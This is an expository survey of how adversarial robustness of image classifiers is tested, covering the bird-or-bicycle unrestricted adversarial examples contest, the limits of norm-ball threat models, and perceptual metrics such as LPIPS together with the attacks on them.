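An attacker can also submit an ordinary input unaltered and hope that the model gets it wrong. Gilmer and colleagues call this the test set attack. Every defence they surveyed makes some errors on unaltered inputs, so the attack sometimes works against each of them, and hardening can make it work more often. An attacker submitting randomly chosen pictures to Mądry and colleagues' large CIFAR-10 network would need about 21 tries on average to get an error after normal training, but only about 8 after hardening.

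Li and colleagues' malware detector had the same problem. The undefended version caught 70.3% of unaltered malware, while the version that best resisted PGD at 8/255 caught 57.5%. The share of malware that got through without the attacker changing it therefore rose from 29.7% to 42.5%. Gilmer and colleagues recommend assuming that a defence makes a system less secure if it increases errors on ordinary inputs.

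Ian Goodfellow disagreed with his co-authors on this point and set out his own view in a subsection of the same paper. He argues that for security the frequency of errors often matters less than whether an attacker can find them easily, repeat them and use them against other models. Designers should weigh the two kinds of error by how often they expect attacks. If a share p of inputs comes from attackers, the model to choose is the one with the lowest value of

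(1 − p) · error on ordinary inputs + p · error under attack

In his example, one hardened model beats an undefended one only if attackers using the specified attack account for at least 7.1% of inputs. Another hardened model is never the best choice, whatever that share is. The designer still has to know which attack to expect to make this calculation.

### The scientific case for small changes

In their 2018 critique, Gilmer and colleagues accept that researchers can have good reasons unrelated to security for studying small changes. Szegedy and colleagues were not working on security when they made the original discovery. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy intended the norm ball as an easily evaluated toy problem, and hoped that its solution would carry over to harder ones. Goodfellow adds in a footnote that such work can expose basic shortcomings of deep networks and may later help with security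 too. Gilmer and colleagues ask researchers who study small changes either to adopt a realistic threat model or to state a reason other than security.

Its objection to the toy problem is that progress on it had not transferred as hoped. By 2018, the best norm-ball defences were trained directly against the norm-ball score, and their robustness did not seem to extend to other threat models. Singh and colleagues' later results for l1 and l2 changes weaken that claim within the lp family, while Li and colleagues' malware results agree with it.

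As a practical alternative, Gilmer and colleagues suggest collecting several families of content-preserving changes, leaving at least one out of training, and then testing the model on what was left out. This would estimate how well a defence copes with changes its designers did not anticipate, without relying on a worst-case search, which had already produced inflated scores for 18 defences. It is hard to decide which changes preserve content, and Gilmer and colleagues know of no function that can do it. The bird-or-bicycle contest, announced later in 2018, used human judges to make that decision.

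## The view that a model should never be confidently wrong on a clear input

In *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, Brown, Carlini and colleagues (2018) wanted systems that "never make confident mistakes". A model makes a confident mistake when it gives the wrong label to an unambiguous input although it was free to abstain. An input is unambiguous if all human judges confidently give it the same label. Human judges are needed because attackers may submit any picture at all, so a tester can no longer copy the correct label from an original. The researchers proposed a contest in which a model has to tell birds from bicycles but may abstain when it is unsure. An attacker wins by finding an unambiguous picture of one that the model labels as the other.

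Under Brown and colleagues' standard, a model fails if anyone can find a single clear picture that it confidently gets wrong. Researchers who work with norm balls instead try to lower an error rate, and Gilmer and colleagues mainly wanted tests to match real attackers.

### The rules of the contest

Brown and colleagues wanted a task on which people could reliably label any picture and on which ordinary machine learning already made no errors on unaltered test images. They also wanted one that a hand-written program could not solve, because they were interested in the security of learned models. Attackers could use any technique. Brown and Olsson (2018), in *Introducing the Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge*, suggest photographing birds, rendering them in 3D software, combining images in an editor or producing new ones with a generative model. The proposed procedure was as follows:

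1. A defender submits a model that answers "bird", "bicycle" or "abstain". To qualify, it must meet an 80% requirement on a private set of clean images and withstand every adversarial example that attackers have submitted so far.
2. The organizers publish the model with its weights and its training code. Attackers therefore have white-box access, meaning that they can inspect everything and design an attack for that model.
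3. Every few weeks, a review board "stakes" the defences it thinks have a chance, by offering a small cash prize to whoever breaks one. A team can also stake its own defence with its own money, and gets the money back if nobody breaks it.
4. Attackers upload their images, with a limit of ten attacks a day for each team. At the end of the week the organizers publish the images and send each one to at least three human judges.
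5. If the judges unanimously give an image one label and the model gave it the other, the attacker has broken the defence and collects the prize. A defender who finds the image ambiguous can appeal to the review board.
6. The first defence to survive for 90 days after staking wins half of the total prize pool. The other half pays the attackers.

Brown and colleagues planned to decide the size of the prize pool later. They wanted the contest to have no fixed end date, so that attackers and defenders could keep responding to each other.

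An image is a valid attack only if every judge answers "definitely yes" to one class and "definitely no" to the other, and is confident that no other judge would disagree. The bird or bicycle must fill at least half of the image and lie wholly inside the frame, with nothing in front of it, which rules out a sparrow behind a twig or a bicycle with its back wheel outside the frame. It must also be real or a photorealistic rendering, so paintings and toys do not count. Despite its name, the contest restricts what an image can show, but it does not limit how far an image may be from any other image.

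Requiring a unanimous vote protects defenders from unfair defeats, but it also rejects some of the attackers' valid images. If each of three judges independently had a 5% chance of hesitating over a clear picture, the panel would reject about 14% of clear pictures, since 0.95³ ≈ 0.86. Brown and colleagues expected that an attacker whose valid image was rejected would usually upload a similar one. The review board would also re-examine every rejected image before awarding the defender prize. Later studies of human ratings have measured how often attacked pictures keep their labels.

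### What abstaining allows

The rules include the 80% requirement because a model that always abstained would never make a confident mistake. Brown and colleagues word the requirement in two ways: in the main text, a model must reach 80% accuracy on the private images, while in an appendix it must reach perfect accuracy on 80% of them. A model that labelled all 1,000 images in a set and got 200 wrong would pass under the first wording despite making 200 confident mistakes. The second wording suits the contest better and fits another rule in the same appendix, which lets a model abstain on at most 20% of the private images.

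A model may abstain on any other input, without limit. Defenders therefore have an incentive to build a model that answers only when an image closely resembles those in the private set. The organizers planned to keep that set secret and reserved the right to run further tests, but a team that submitted many models might still learn something about the set from which ones qualified. The rules would also allow a defence that abstains when it detects signs of tampering.

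How much this matters depends on what a system can do instead of answering. Brown and colleagues give the example of a home assistant that interprets its owner's speech as a request to text a sensitive message to somebody. If the recipient is unclear, the assistant can ask. A self-driving car at speed has no equally easy option, and an attacker who only wants to stop a system from working succeeds if it abstains. The contest does not penalize abstaining under attack, so a winning model might not be useful in such cases.

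### Why one image is enough

Let f(x) be the model's answer for image x, and let h₁(x), …, h_k(x) be the labels that the k judges give it, with k at least 3. The attacker wins if, for y equal to either "bird" or "bicycle",

h₁(x) = h₂(x) = … = h_k(x) = y  and  f(x) = ȳ

where ȳ is the other of the two classes. If every judge answers "bird" and the model answers "bicycle", the attack succeeds. It fails if the model abstains, and it also fails if even one judge is uncertain.

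Write W(x) = 1 when this condition holds and W(x) = 0 when it does not. A defence survives only if

max W(x) = 0 over all images x that attackers submit

Robust accuracy is an average, and it can rank two models in the opposite order from the contest. A model that correctly labels 9,999 of 10,000 attacked test pictures and gives a confident wrong answer on the last has a robust accuracy of 99.99%, far above anything on RobustBench, but it loses the contest if the judges accept that last picture. A model that abstains on all 10,000 has a robust accuracy of zero, because an abstention is not a correct label, yet it is still in the running for the prize.

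White-box access makes the single-failure rule very demanding, even against an attacker with no special skill. Suppose a defence is confidently wrong on one in 10,000 clear photographs of birds. An attacker can run the published model on a private collection of unaltered bird photographs and submit only one that fails, so the limit of ten attacks a day doesn't protect the defence. Even if the defence took a minute per image on a single graphics processor, the slowest speed the rules allow, the attacker would need only about a week on average to find a failure.

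The weakness of this standard is that it treats a model that errs on one bizarre rendering the same as a model that errs on every tilted bicycle. Brown and colleagues' proposal allows smaller prizes for defences that last fewer than 90 days, and survival time would give a rough ranking. But survival time also depends on how many capable people attack a defence, which depends on the prize.

Goodfellow, one of the proposal's co-authors, had earlier advised weighting errors by how often attacks are expected. A designer who followed that advice might well accept a rare confident mistake in exchange for fewer abstentions. Whether that trade is reasonable depends on how bad the mistake would be.

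### Accidents and the worst case

Brown and colleagues want to prevent confident mistakes to avoid accidents as well as to defend against attacks. They give the example of a self-driving car whose vision system reports with high confidence that nobody is in front of the car when someone is, which can happen without an attacker. Designers can't simply trust the system's high-confidence outputs, because such systems often report high confidence even when they are blatantly wrong.

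The link between attacks and accidents is a matter of logic. Suppose that for every unambiguous image x with correct label y(x),

f(x) = y(x)  or  f(x) = abstain

If a model is never confidently wrong on a clear image, it makes no difference whether the image came from an attacker, a dirty lens or unusual evening light. Average accuracy on a test set doesn't provide this guarantee, because the model may encounter kinds of images that the test set lacked. A 90-day record doesn't provide it either, since it shows only that the people who tried did not find a counterexample. The guarantee would also cover only unambiguous images, and a pedestrian half hidden by a parked van would not meet criteria like those the judges apply to birds and bicycles.

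Christiano gave a more general version of this motive in an essay of 1 February 2018, seven months before the contest. He argued that powerful systems need more than good average performance on the training data, because a system that fails might quickly cause irreversible damage. In his view, such a system must never fail too badly, even in unfamiliar conditions or with small probability. He considered this difficulty one of the most likely reasons why it might be impossible to make AI systems built with known methods do what people want.

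The essay describes three approaches: adversarial training on inputs that cause a catastrophe, verification that no such input exists, and transparency, which means looking inside a model to learn when it would fail. Christiano thought the basic problem with adversarial training was that the search would always miss some failures. As an illustration, he supposed that finding the Nth failure takes 2^N seconds. The 22nd failure would then take about 49 days to find and the 23rd about 97, so a 90-day search would just miss the 23rd. The 40th would take nearly 35,000 years, but a system in wide use might still run into it by chance.

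Verification needs an exact definition of failure, and nobody can write one for "looks like a bird". Christiano's partial answer was an overseer, a person or trusted system that can recognize a catastrophic output when shown one. The human judges in the contest have a similar role, but consulting them is slow and expensive, so Brown and colleagues limited the number of attacks. One reader of the essay doubted that adversarial training would ever provide a guarantee, because it might find every failure but it would be very hard to *know* that it had. The same objection applies to a defence that has survived the contest's 90 days.

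The contest and the essay define failure differently. Christiano was mainly concerned with malign failures, in which a system uses its intelligence to do something actively harmful, and much of his optimism rested on that narrower aim. The contest also forbids mistakes of incompetence, such as classifying a heron as a bicycle. Malign failures might therefore still be avoidable even if every bird-or-bicycle model failed. A winning model would not show that they are avoidable, because an image classifier does not make or carry out plans.

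Researchers later tried to reach very low failure rates with language models. In the 2022 AXRP podcast episode *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*, Ziegler describes how his group tried to find examples on which a model fails and train it to do better on them. As with birds and bicycles, no computer program could determine what counted as a failure.

### Counting the images in a norm ball

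Brown and colleagues also tried to show by counting how little of the space of images a bounded test covers. They take images of 229 by 229 pixels, or 52,441 pixels in all, and give each pixel 256 possible values, so there are 256^52441 possible images. With an l∞ budget of 16, they allow each pixel at most 32 values. They then multiply by the 40,152 test images of a 2014 ImageNet competition and ignore any overlap between the balls. The share of all images that lie in at least one ball is then at most

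40,152 × (32/256)^52441

They give the result as about 10^−4494, which is wrong. Since 32/256 is 1/8, the base-10 logarithm is

log₁₀ 40,152 − 52,441 × log₁₀ 8 ≈ 4.6 − 47,358.9 ≈ −47,354.3

The formula therefore gives about 10^−47354. It also has a small error, because it uses 32 possible values for a pixel that can move by up to 16 levels in either direction or stay as it is, which makes 33. Correcting this gives a share of about 10^−46654. Colour images have three numbers per pixel, which would roughly triple the exponent.

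The share is still minute after these corrections, but this is a weak argument against norm balls, because the share is minute only because there are so many pixels. With one pixel, the ball holds an eighth of the possibilities, with two pixels a sixty-fourth, and with four pixels one in 4,096. Any collection of real pictures would look equally negligible on this measure. A trillion different photographs would make up about 10^−126279 of all possible greyscale images of this size, yet nobody would conclude that a test on them was worthless.

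Almost all the images in the count are random noise, in which a person would see nothing. Brown and Olsson list random noise among the images that the contest's organizers discard as "not obvious". The count gives no information about the share of *unambiguous* pictures of birds and bicycles that lie outside the balls, which would be a useful figure.

Bounded tests leave out inputs that matter. A new photograph of a bird will almost certainly differ from every existing test picture by more than 16 levels at some pixel, so it will lie outside every ball, even though the classifier is supposed to handle such pictures. Experiments are needed to measure how often models fail on these inputs.

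### The warm-up

Before opening the contest, the organizers wanted evidence that somebody could at least withstand a fixed set of attacks. They set three, and ran the same methods against every model:

- SPSA, which made 1,000 adversarial examples inside an l∞ ball.
- A spatial attack, which made 1,000 by trying a grid of shifts and rotations.
- The boundary attack, which made 100 inside an l2 ball.

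*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge*, Ecosyste.ms' index copy of the project's online repository, reproduces the leaderboard. All figures are accuracy at 80% coverage, where coverage is the share of images for which a model gives an answer. "Corruptions" are common kinds of image damage that no attacker designed.

| Model | Date | Clean | Corruptions | Spatial | SPSA | Boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
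| ResNet trained on ImageNet, undefended | Sept 2018 | 100.0% | 99.2% | 92.2% | 1.6% | 4.0% |
| ResNet trained on birds and bicycles, undefended | Oct 2018 | 98.8% | 74.6% | 49.5% | 2.5% | 8.0% |
| TRADESv2 | Jan 2019 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.5% | 100.0% | 95.0% |
| LLR_ADV_TRAIN | Dec 2019 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |

The network in the first row made no errors on unaltered pictures and few on corrupted or rotated ones, yet it was right only 1.6% of the time under SPSA. Small pixel changes caused these errors even though the task was a two-way choice that any child could make. TRADESv2 did far better, but its scores of 95.0% and 99.5% both mean that it made some confident mistakes. Under the rules of the full contest, it would have lost if judges had accepted just one of the pictures it got wrong.

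Chongli Qin and Jonathan Uesato, first author of the 2018 paper from which the organizers took their SPSA attack, submitted the last entry. It builds on a method from *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, by Qin, Martens and colleagues, which trains a model so that its loss is nearly linear around each training picture. Qin and colleagues designed the method for norm-bounded changes.

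### How added noise beats two of the attacks

A perfect score in the warm-up is weaker evidence of robustness than it seems. Brown and colleagues showed this themselves with a "defence" a few lines long that completely stops both SPSA and the boundary attack. It adds a little random noise to the image, passes the result to an ordinary network, and reports exactly 1 for the class with the higher score and exactly 0 for the other.

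The noise defeats the boundary attack, which needs only the model's final answer. The attack starts from a picture that the model already gets wrong and moves it step by step towards the original, staying just on the wrong side of the border between the two answers. Fresh noise at every query shifts the border slightly, so a step that landed on the wrong side on one query may land on the right side on the next, and the attack can no longer follow the border reliably.

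Rounding the output to 1 or 0 defeats SPSA, which estimates a gradient without seeing inside the model. It picks a random list u of +1s and −1s, moves the picture a tiny distance σ in that direction and then in the opposite one, and compares the model's outputs J:

estimated gradient = average over many u of [ J(x + σu) − J(x − σu) ] / 2σ · u

Suppose the network's probability for "bird" is 0.900 on one side and 0.896 on the other, with σ = 0.001. The fraction is 0.004/0.002 = 2, which is positive, so moving along u raises the probability. After rounding, both outputs are 1 and the fraction is zero. The same happens for nearly every u, so the attack has no direction to follow.

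Neither trick makes the underlying network better at recognizing birds. An attacker who read the code could remove the rounding, average over the noise and use the network's gradients. The tricks don't affect the spatial attack because it tries every shift and rotation on its grid instead of following gradients.

For this reason Brown and colleagues treated the warm-up as preliminary and relied on human attackers for the real test. *Adversarial Vision Challenge*, which describes another two-player contest, makes a similar case. It compares the problem to cryptography, where a design is trusted after it withstands attacks aimed specifically at it. Attackers in that contest could query individual models, whereas Brown and colleagues would also give attackers the code. Tramèr and colleagues later broke thirteen published defences, which supports the case for targeted attacks.

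There is no sign that Qin and Uesato's entry relied on noise or rounding, and its code is public. Still, an error-free result on 1,000 pictures doesn't rule out failures on others. Even if those pictures were a random sample of what attackers might submit, the true failure rate could be as high as about 0.3%, since a model with that rate would still have about a 5% chance of making no errors ((1 − 0.003)^1000 ≈ 0.05). At that rate, an attacker could find a failure within a day, even against the slowest model the rules allow.

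### What became of the contest

A notice from the organizers, dated April 2020, said that Qin and colleagues claimed to have solved the warm-up. The organizers were verifying the claim with their advisory board and "preparing to launch the full-fledged version of the contest". The repository's front page still showed the notice in November 2025. The files were last changed on 17 September 2020, according to Good First Issue's *unrestricted-adversarial-examples*, a listing of the project updated in December 2025. The repository is now under the name of Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization.

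Web searches turn up no sign that the full contest launched or awarded a prize, and no explanation from the organizers. Brown and Olsson's announcement was still online in August 2026, without an update. Alibaba Security's *Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet* (2021), run with Tsinghua University, was a separate competition.

The organizers may have lost interest, changed jobs or decided that the format would not work. Olsson's remarks from the time suggest the original concern was sincere. In *PhD or programming?* (2018), an interview Wiblin and Harris published two months after the announcement, she called small pixel changes a valuable toy problem but not a realistic threat model, and expected the field to need a new paradigm. As far as the public record shows, no defence has faced paid attackers under these rules, so the contest provides no evidence on whether a model can meet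 its standard, even for birds and bicycles.

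## The view that a better measure of visual similarity should replace the norm

Brown and colleagues' contest needed at least three people to look at every attack. Some researchers would rather keep the bounded test, which a computer can run alone, and replace only its distance measure. If that measure matched how different two pictures look to people, a tester could permit every change that people overlook, including a slight rotation, and forbid the rest.

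### What people see at a fixed distance

Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018) point out in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples* that a distance limit can fail in two ways. It can exclude pictures that look like the original, leaving them untested. It can also admit pictures that look like something else, so that the test scores models against answers people wouldn't give.

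Rotated photographs, like Gilmer and colleagues' one-pixel shift, show that small norm balls exclude some visually similar images. Engstrom and colleagues fooled a classifier by slightly rotating and shifting small photographs of a dog and a horse. Each altered photograph still looked much like its original, but with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, it was at least 15.83 away in l2 distance and at least 0.87 away in l∞ distance.

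To find out whether norms also admit too much, Sharif and colleagues ran three online studies, one for each norm, with 399 American participants in all. Each participant picked one of ten labels for each of 25 pictures. One group saw unaltered pictures. Another saw adversarial examples that the researchers had tried to keep looking the same, and a third saw pictures at a similar distance that were meant to mislead people as well as the model. For l0, a member of the team edited handwritten digits by hand. For the other norms, a program raised or lowered each picture's SSIM, an older similarity score based on statistics of small regions. The participants' average accuracy was as follows:

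| Pictures and distance from the original | Unaltered | Altered to look the same | Altered to mislead people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, about 4% to 5% of pixels changed (l0) | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| CIFAR-10, l2 distance of 6 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| CIFAR-10, l∞ distance of 0.1 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

The study's l2 distance of 6 on CIFAR-10 is twelve times the usual budget of 0.5, and its l∞ distance of 0.1 is more than three times the usual 8/255. Sharif and colleagues chose the l2 distance themselves because they found no published limit, and they accept that people might not be fooled at smaller distances. The study therefore doesn't show that people misread pictures inside the standard CIFAR-10 balls.

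The study does show that l2 distance is a poor guide to appearance. Two sets of pictures, both at a distance of 6, gave 89% and 57% accuracy, while the tilted dog was more than two and a half times as far from the original and still looked like the same dog. Any l2 budget large enough to include the tilted dog would also include every misleading picture in the study. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (Goodfellow, 2018) gives a similar example with handwritten digits, where l0, l1 and l2 all place some digits of different classes closer together than a digit and a noisy copy of itself.

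SSIM did not solve the problem. The horse and its tilted copy scored only 0.36 out of 1 for similarity. Two portraits that differed by a swapped face scored 0.95, higher than the 0.87 for a portrait and a noisy copy of it. Sharif and colleagues recommended that researchers run tests with people as well as compute such scores.

Another candidate is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much brightness one would have to move, and how far, to turn one picture into another:

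W(x, x′) = min Σ πᵢⱼ · cᵢⱼ

The Wasserstein distance between pictures x and x′ is the minimum of Σᵢⱼ πᵢⱼcᵢⱼ over all ways of turning x into x′, where πᵢⱼ is the amount of brightness moved from pixel i to pixel j and cᵢⱼ is the distance between those pixels. If a single white dot moves across a black background, the l2 change is √2 whether it moves one pixel or a hundred, but the Wasserstein distance rises from 1 to 100. Wong, Schmidt and Kolter proposed limiting attacks by Wasserstein distance in 2019. But the basic definition compares only pictures with the same total brightness, and a change that is small by this measure can still alter what a picture shows. For example, moving a little ink a short way can close the gaps in a handwritten 3 and make it an 8.

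### From perceptual distance to LPIPS

The fullest proposal for replacing the norm comes from Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*. They start from an ideal measure, the true perceptual distance d*(x₁, x₂), which they define as how different two images appear to people. Below some threshold ε*, people cannot tell the two apart. The ideal test would then search all pictures x̃ with

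d*(x, x̃) ≤ ε*

The threshold may differ between pictures, since the same change can be easier to spot on a clear sky than on gravel. Nobody can compute d*, so Laidlaw and colleagues instead use LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity), a distance computed by a neural network. They call the resulting set of permitted inputs the neural perceptual threat model.

Zhang, Isola and colleagues introduced LPIPS in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* (2018). They showed people a small crop of a photograph and two distorted versions, asked which version was closer to the original, and collected about 484,000 such judgements. They checked how often various measures agreed with people's choices. Guessing would score 50%. Averaged over six test sets, l2 scored 63.2% and SSIM 63.1%, while distances computed inside three ordinary image classifiers scored between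 67.0% and 68.9%. People agreed with one another only 73.9% of the time, so the best of the three networks closed about half the gap between l2 and people.

Laidlaw and colleagues compute LPIPS with a network g that has L layers. Each layer turns the picture into a grid of w by h positions and produces a list of numbers at each position, one for each visual pattern that the layer responds to. The calculation is

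φ(x) = ( ĝ₁(x)/√(w₁h₁), …, ĝ_L(x)/√(w_L h_L) )

d(x₁, x₂) = ‖φ(x₁) − φ(x₂)‖₂

The hat on ĝ means the list at each position has been rescaled to length 1, so only the proportions between patterns affect the distance. Dividing by √(wh) stops layers with large grids from dominating the distance. φ(x) joins the results for all layers into one long list, and the distance between two pictures is the straight-line distance between their lists.

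A network with one layer, two positions and two patterns might give (3, 4) and (0, 2) for the first picture, and (4, 3) and (0, 5) for the second. After rescaling, these become (0.6, 0.8) and (0, 1) for the first picture, and (0.8, 0.6) and (0, 1) for the second. The second position now adds nothing to the distance, although its response rose from 2 to 5. The first position differs by (−0.2, 0.2), so the distance is √((0.04 + 0.04)/2) = 0.2.

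Zhang and colleagues' original formula also squares the distances and multiplies each pattern by a weight fitted to human judgements. Laidlaw and colleagues leave out the weights because LPIPS works well without them. They usually compute LPIPS with the five main layers of AlexNet. Those layers produce no negative numbers, so each layer can add at most 2 to the squared distance, and the distance between two pictures can't exceed √10, or about 3.16. Most of their tests use a budget of 0.5.

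### The Lagrangian perceptual attack

An attacker who must stay within an LPIPS budget is bounded, but not by a norm ball in the input space, because a small LPIPS distance can go with a large change in pixel values. The set of permitted pictures has an irregular shape, which makes it harder to search than a norm ball. Laidlaw and colleagues' strongest attack, the Lagrangian perceptual attack (LPA), therefore lets the search leave the permitted set but makes that costly. It tries to maximize

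ℒ(f(x̃), y) − λ · max(0, d(x̃, x) − ε)

The first term is the model's highest score for any wrong label minus its score for the right one, so it turns positive once the model errs. The second term is zero within the budget and grows with the excess outside it. The attacker proceeds as follows:

1. Add a little random noise to the picture and set λ to 0.01.
2. Compute the gradient of the whole expression with respect to the pixels, which gives a direction.
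3. Make a short trial move in that direction to see how fast LPIPS changes. If a move of length 0.1 changes LPIPS by 0.02, a step of 0.05 in LPIPS needs a move of about 0.25.
4. Take that step and repeat, shrinking the steps gradually to a tenth of their first size.
5. If the picture ends up over budget, multiply λ by 10 and search again, for five searches in all.
6. If the last picture is still over budget, pull it back with Newton's method, which finds an approximate solution by repeated correction.

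Projecting an image back into an LPIPS ball is only approximate, unlike projecting it into an l2 or l∞ ball, and the choice of approximation affects the measured robustness. Laidlaw and colleagues built an LPIPS version of PGD, and one hardened model had 45.2% accuracy against it with one projection method and 28.7% with another. A tester who used only the weaker version would have overestimated the model's accuracy under attack by more than 16 points.

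### Checking LPIPS against people

The judgements that Zhang and colleagues collected mostly concerned ordinary distortions such as blur and noise, so Laidlaw and colleagues ran a new study on adversarial examples. They used seven attacks, each with a small, a medium and a large budget: l∞, l2, changes to the frequencies in a picture (which they call JPEG attacks), warping, recolouring and their own two perceptual attacks. Online participants saw a photograph and its altered version in either order, each for one second with a blank screen for a quarter of a second in between, and said whether the two were the same. The study collected about 14,000 answers on 2,800 pairs. Participants called identical pictures different 4.1% of the time.

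For each attack, the researchers compared the average LPIPS distance with the share of image pairs that participants called different. The correlation was 0.94 when LPIPS used AlexNet. A normally trained ResNet-50, a larger and newer network, did nearly as well, and even an untrained network matched people's judgments better than l2 distance did.

The 0.94 is a correlation between averages, but attackers choose individual pictures, and a measure can get averages right while misjudging many of those. Even the averages are open to doubt, because participants called 27% of the LPA pairs different but only 9% of the pairs from the PGD-style attack, although both perceptual attacks had the same medium budget of 0.5. Some of the permitted changes were also visible: at the medium budgets, participants noticed 11% of the l∞ changes, 12% of the l2 changes and 42% of the recolourings. A 2025 study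 also compared 15 image metrics with human ratings.

### Training on perceptual attacks

Perceptual adversarial training (PAT) uses the min-max method of Mądry and colleagues with an LPIPS ball in place of the norm ball. The trainer chooses the weights θ that solve

minimize over θ: the average over training pictures of max { L(θ, x̃, y) : d(x̃, x) ≤ ε }

The full LPA would be too slow for training, so the trainer runs a single search in which λ rises from 1 to 10 and skips the final step that brings a picture back within the budget. Some training pictures therefore exceed the budget. The trainer can compute LPIPS with either a fixed AlexNet or the model being trained. Laidlaw and colleagues call the second option self-bounded, and under it the measure changes as the model learns.

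They tested the method on ImageNet-100, which contains every tenth category of ImageNet, using the medium budgets from the human study. A normally trained model had 89.1% accuracy on unaltered pictures and 0.0% against the five non-perceptual attacks together. In the table of hardened models below, the "all five" column gives the share of pictures that a model classified correctly under all of those attacks.

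| Training | Unaltered | l∞ | l2 | JPEG | Warping | Recolouring | All five | LPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| l∞ | 81.7% | 55.7% | 3.7% | 10.8% | 4.6% | 37.5% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| l2 | 75.3% | 46.1% | 41.0% | 56.6% | 22.8% | 31.2% | 12.3% | 0.5% |
| PAT, self-bounded | 72.6% | 45.0% | 37.7% | 53.0% | 51.3% | 45.1% | 32.5% | 2.4% |
| PAT, AlexNet | 75.7% | 46.8% | 41.0% | 55.9% | 39.0% | 40.8% | 25.5% | 1.6% |

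The PAT models were not trained on any of the five attacks, yet the better one classified 32.5% of pictures correctly under every one, compared with 12.3% for the l2-trained model and 0.5% for the l∞-trained model. It did better than the l2 model against warping and recolouring, but slightly worse against the l∞, l2 and JPEG attacks.

Laidlaw and colleagues attribute the gain to how LPIPS and lp distance measure the five attacks. The attacks lie very far apart in lp distance, so a norm ball covering them all would have to be enormous, and training on it would work poorly. LPIPS gives similar distances to attacks that people find about equally noticeable, so a moderate budget can cover most of them.

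On CIFAR-10, they also compared PAT with training on the known attacks. A model trained on whichever of four attacks did the most damage to each picture withstood all four on 21.4% of pictures and had 84.0% accuracy on unaltered ones. Self-bounded PAT did about as well, at 21.9% and 82.4%, in a quarter of the training time and without requiring the attacks to be known in advance. PAT with AlexNet withstood all four on 27.8% of pictures, but its accuracy on unaltered ones was only 71.6%.

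These were striking results in 2020, when even the best lp-trained model on CIFAR-10 withstood all four attacks on fewer than 5% of pictures. But in the same experiments, LPA cut the most robust ImageNet-100 model to 2.4% accuracy and the most robust CIFAR-10 model to 9.8%. Participants in the human study called most of the LPA pairs at this budget identical, so visible changes cannot account for most of that drop. A search found no 2025 or 2026 results on perceptual training, but it was too brief to rule them out, so it is unclear whether the 2020 gains would hold against newer attacks.

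### A measure that attackers can fool

LPIPS is a neural network's output, so the methods that fool classifiers can fool it too. Kettunen, Härkönen and Lehtinen (2019) showed this in *E-LPIPS*, before Laidlaw and colleagues built a threat model on LPIPS. Using photographs, they attacked LPIPS both by raising the measured distance between images that look alike and by lowering it between images that look different.

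In one attack, the researchers measured the LPIPS distance between a photograph and a slightly noisy copy, then moved the photograph as far as possible towards a completely different picture without exceeding that distance. The results looked very different from the original and were, on average, about 16 times as far from it in l2 distance as the noisy copy was. In the other attack, the researchers kept the l2 change very small and raised LPIPS as high as they could. People could hardly see the change, but under one version of LPIPS the distance between the two pictures was about three times that between two unrelated photographs.

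The two weaknesses distort a robustness test in opposite ways, since pictures wrongly included in the LPIPS ball can make the test overstate the risk, while pictures wrongly excluded can make it understate the risk. Laidlaw and colleagues' human study partly addresses wrong inclusions, because participants judged the pictures that LPA produced. But participants did not see the pictures that LPIPS had wrongly excluded, so the study does not address that problem.

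Kettunen and colleagues propose a fix called E-LPIPS. It applies the same random shift, flip, colour change and shrinking to both pictures, measures the LPIPS distance, and averages over many such changes. An attacker then has to find one alteration that works under nearly all of them. Even when the attacker knew about the averaging, the first attack reached only 3 times the distance of the noisy copy, instead of 16. Agreement with human judgements stayed about the same, at 69.16%. Such random changes had failed to protect classifiers, but Kettunen and colleagues suggest that a similarity measure is harder to fool because the attacker has to affect every layer, not just the final answer.

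Later work found the weakness in older and newer measures alike. Ghildyal and Liu (2023), in *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics*, took 12,227 cases in which every human judge had picked the same one of two distorted pictures as closer to an original. They then altered the chosen picture imperceptibly to make the measure rate the other one as closer. They could fool every measure they tested. Alterations made by warping pictures to fool LPIPS also worked on other measures whose internals the attacker could not access. *LipSim* (2023) reports that DreamSim, a more recent measure, lost half its accuracy in such comparisons after a change of size 0.5 and all of it after a change of size 2.

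Because of this weakness, Mangal and colleagues doubted that a proof of robustness could rest on a second network. *LipSim* tries to answer them with a similarity measure whose own robustness is provable. Such a proof limits how far an attacker can push the measure's output, but it can't guarantee that the output matched human perception to begin with. *R-LPIPS* (2023) presents a version of LPIPS built to resist attack. Changes of up to 0.05 in l∞ drove ordinary LPIPS to large values, while R-LPIPS still rated the same pictures as close to their originals. The test was fairly easy for R-LPIPS because the attack targeted ordinary LPIPS.

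### The budget still has to be chosen

A better measure still needs a threshold, and human perception has no sharp one. Participants called LPA's pictures different 14% of the time at a budget of 0.25, 27% at 0.5 and 45% at 1. Someone has to decide which of these rates counts as imperceptible. Sharif and colleagues considered setting a separate threshold for each picture, but without an automatic method, a person would have to check every one.

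The choice of budget also has a large effect on training. When Laidlaw and colleagues lowered the budget for self-bounded PAT on CIFAR-10 from 0.5 to 0.4, the share of pictures on which the model withstood all four attacks fell from 21.9% to 4.9%, while accuracy on unaltered pictures rose by less than two points. For PAT with AlexNet, lowering the budget from 1 to 0.7 cut the share from 27.8% to 16.7%. PAT helped against attacks not used in training, but only when the budget was large enough for those attacks. A designer who doesn't know the attacks will find it hard to tell how large the budget must be.

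### Visible changes that keep the label

Even a perfect measure of what people notice would leave out many of the attacks that worry Gilmer and colleagues. An adversarial patch, for example, is a printed pattern that an attacker places in a scene to make a model err. People can see a patch on a stop sign and still recognize the sign. Laidlaw and colleagues say that such patches can fall outside their threat model because it is meant to cover changes that people do not notice, which is a stricter requirement than that the changes leave the correct label unchanged.

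A tester can't fix this by raising the LPIPS budget until it allows patches, because the larger ball may also include pictures of other things. Adding patches as a second family of permitted changes is more promising, but Sharif and colleagues warn that combining measures has limits. A test that accepts pictures satisfying either of two rules includes every misleading picture that either rule allows, while a test that requires both excludes every harmless change that either rule rejects.

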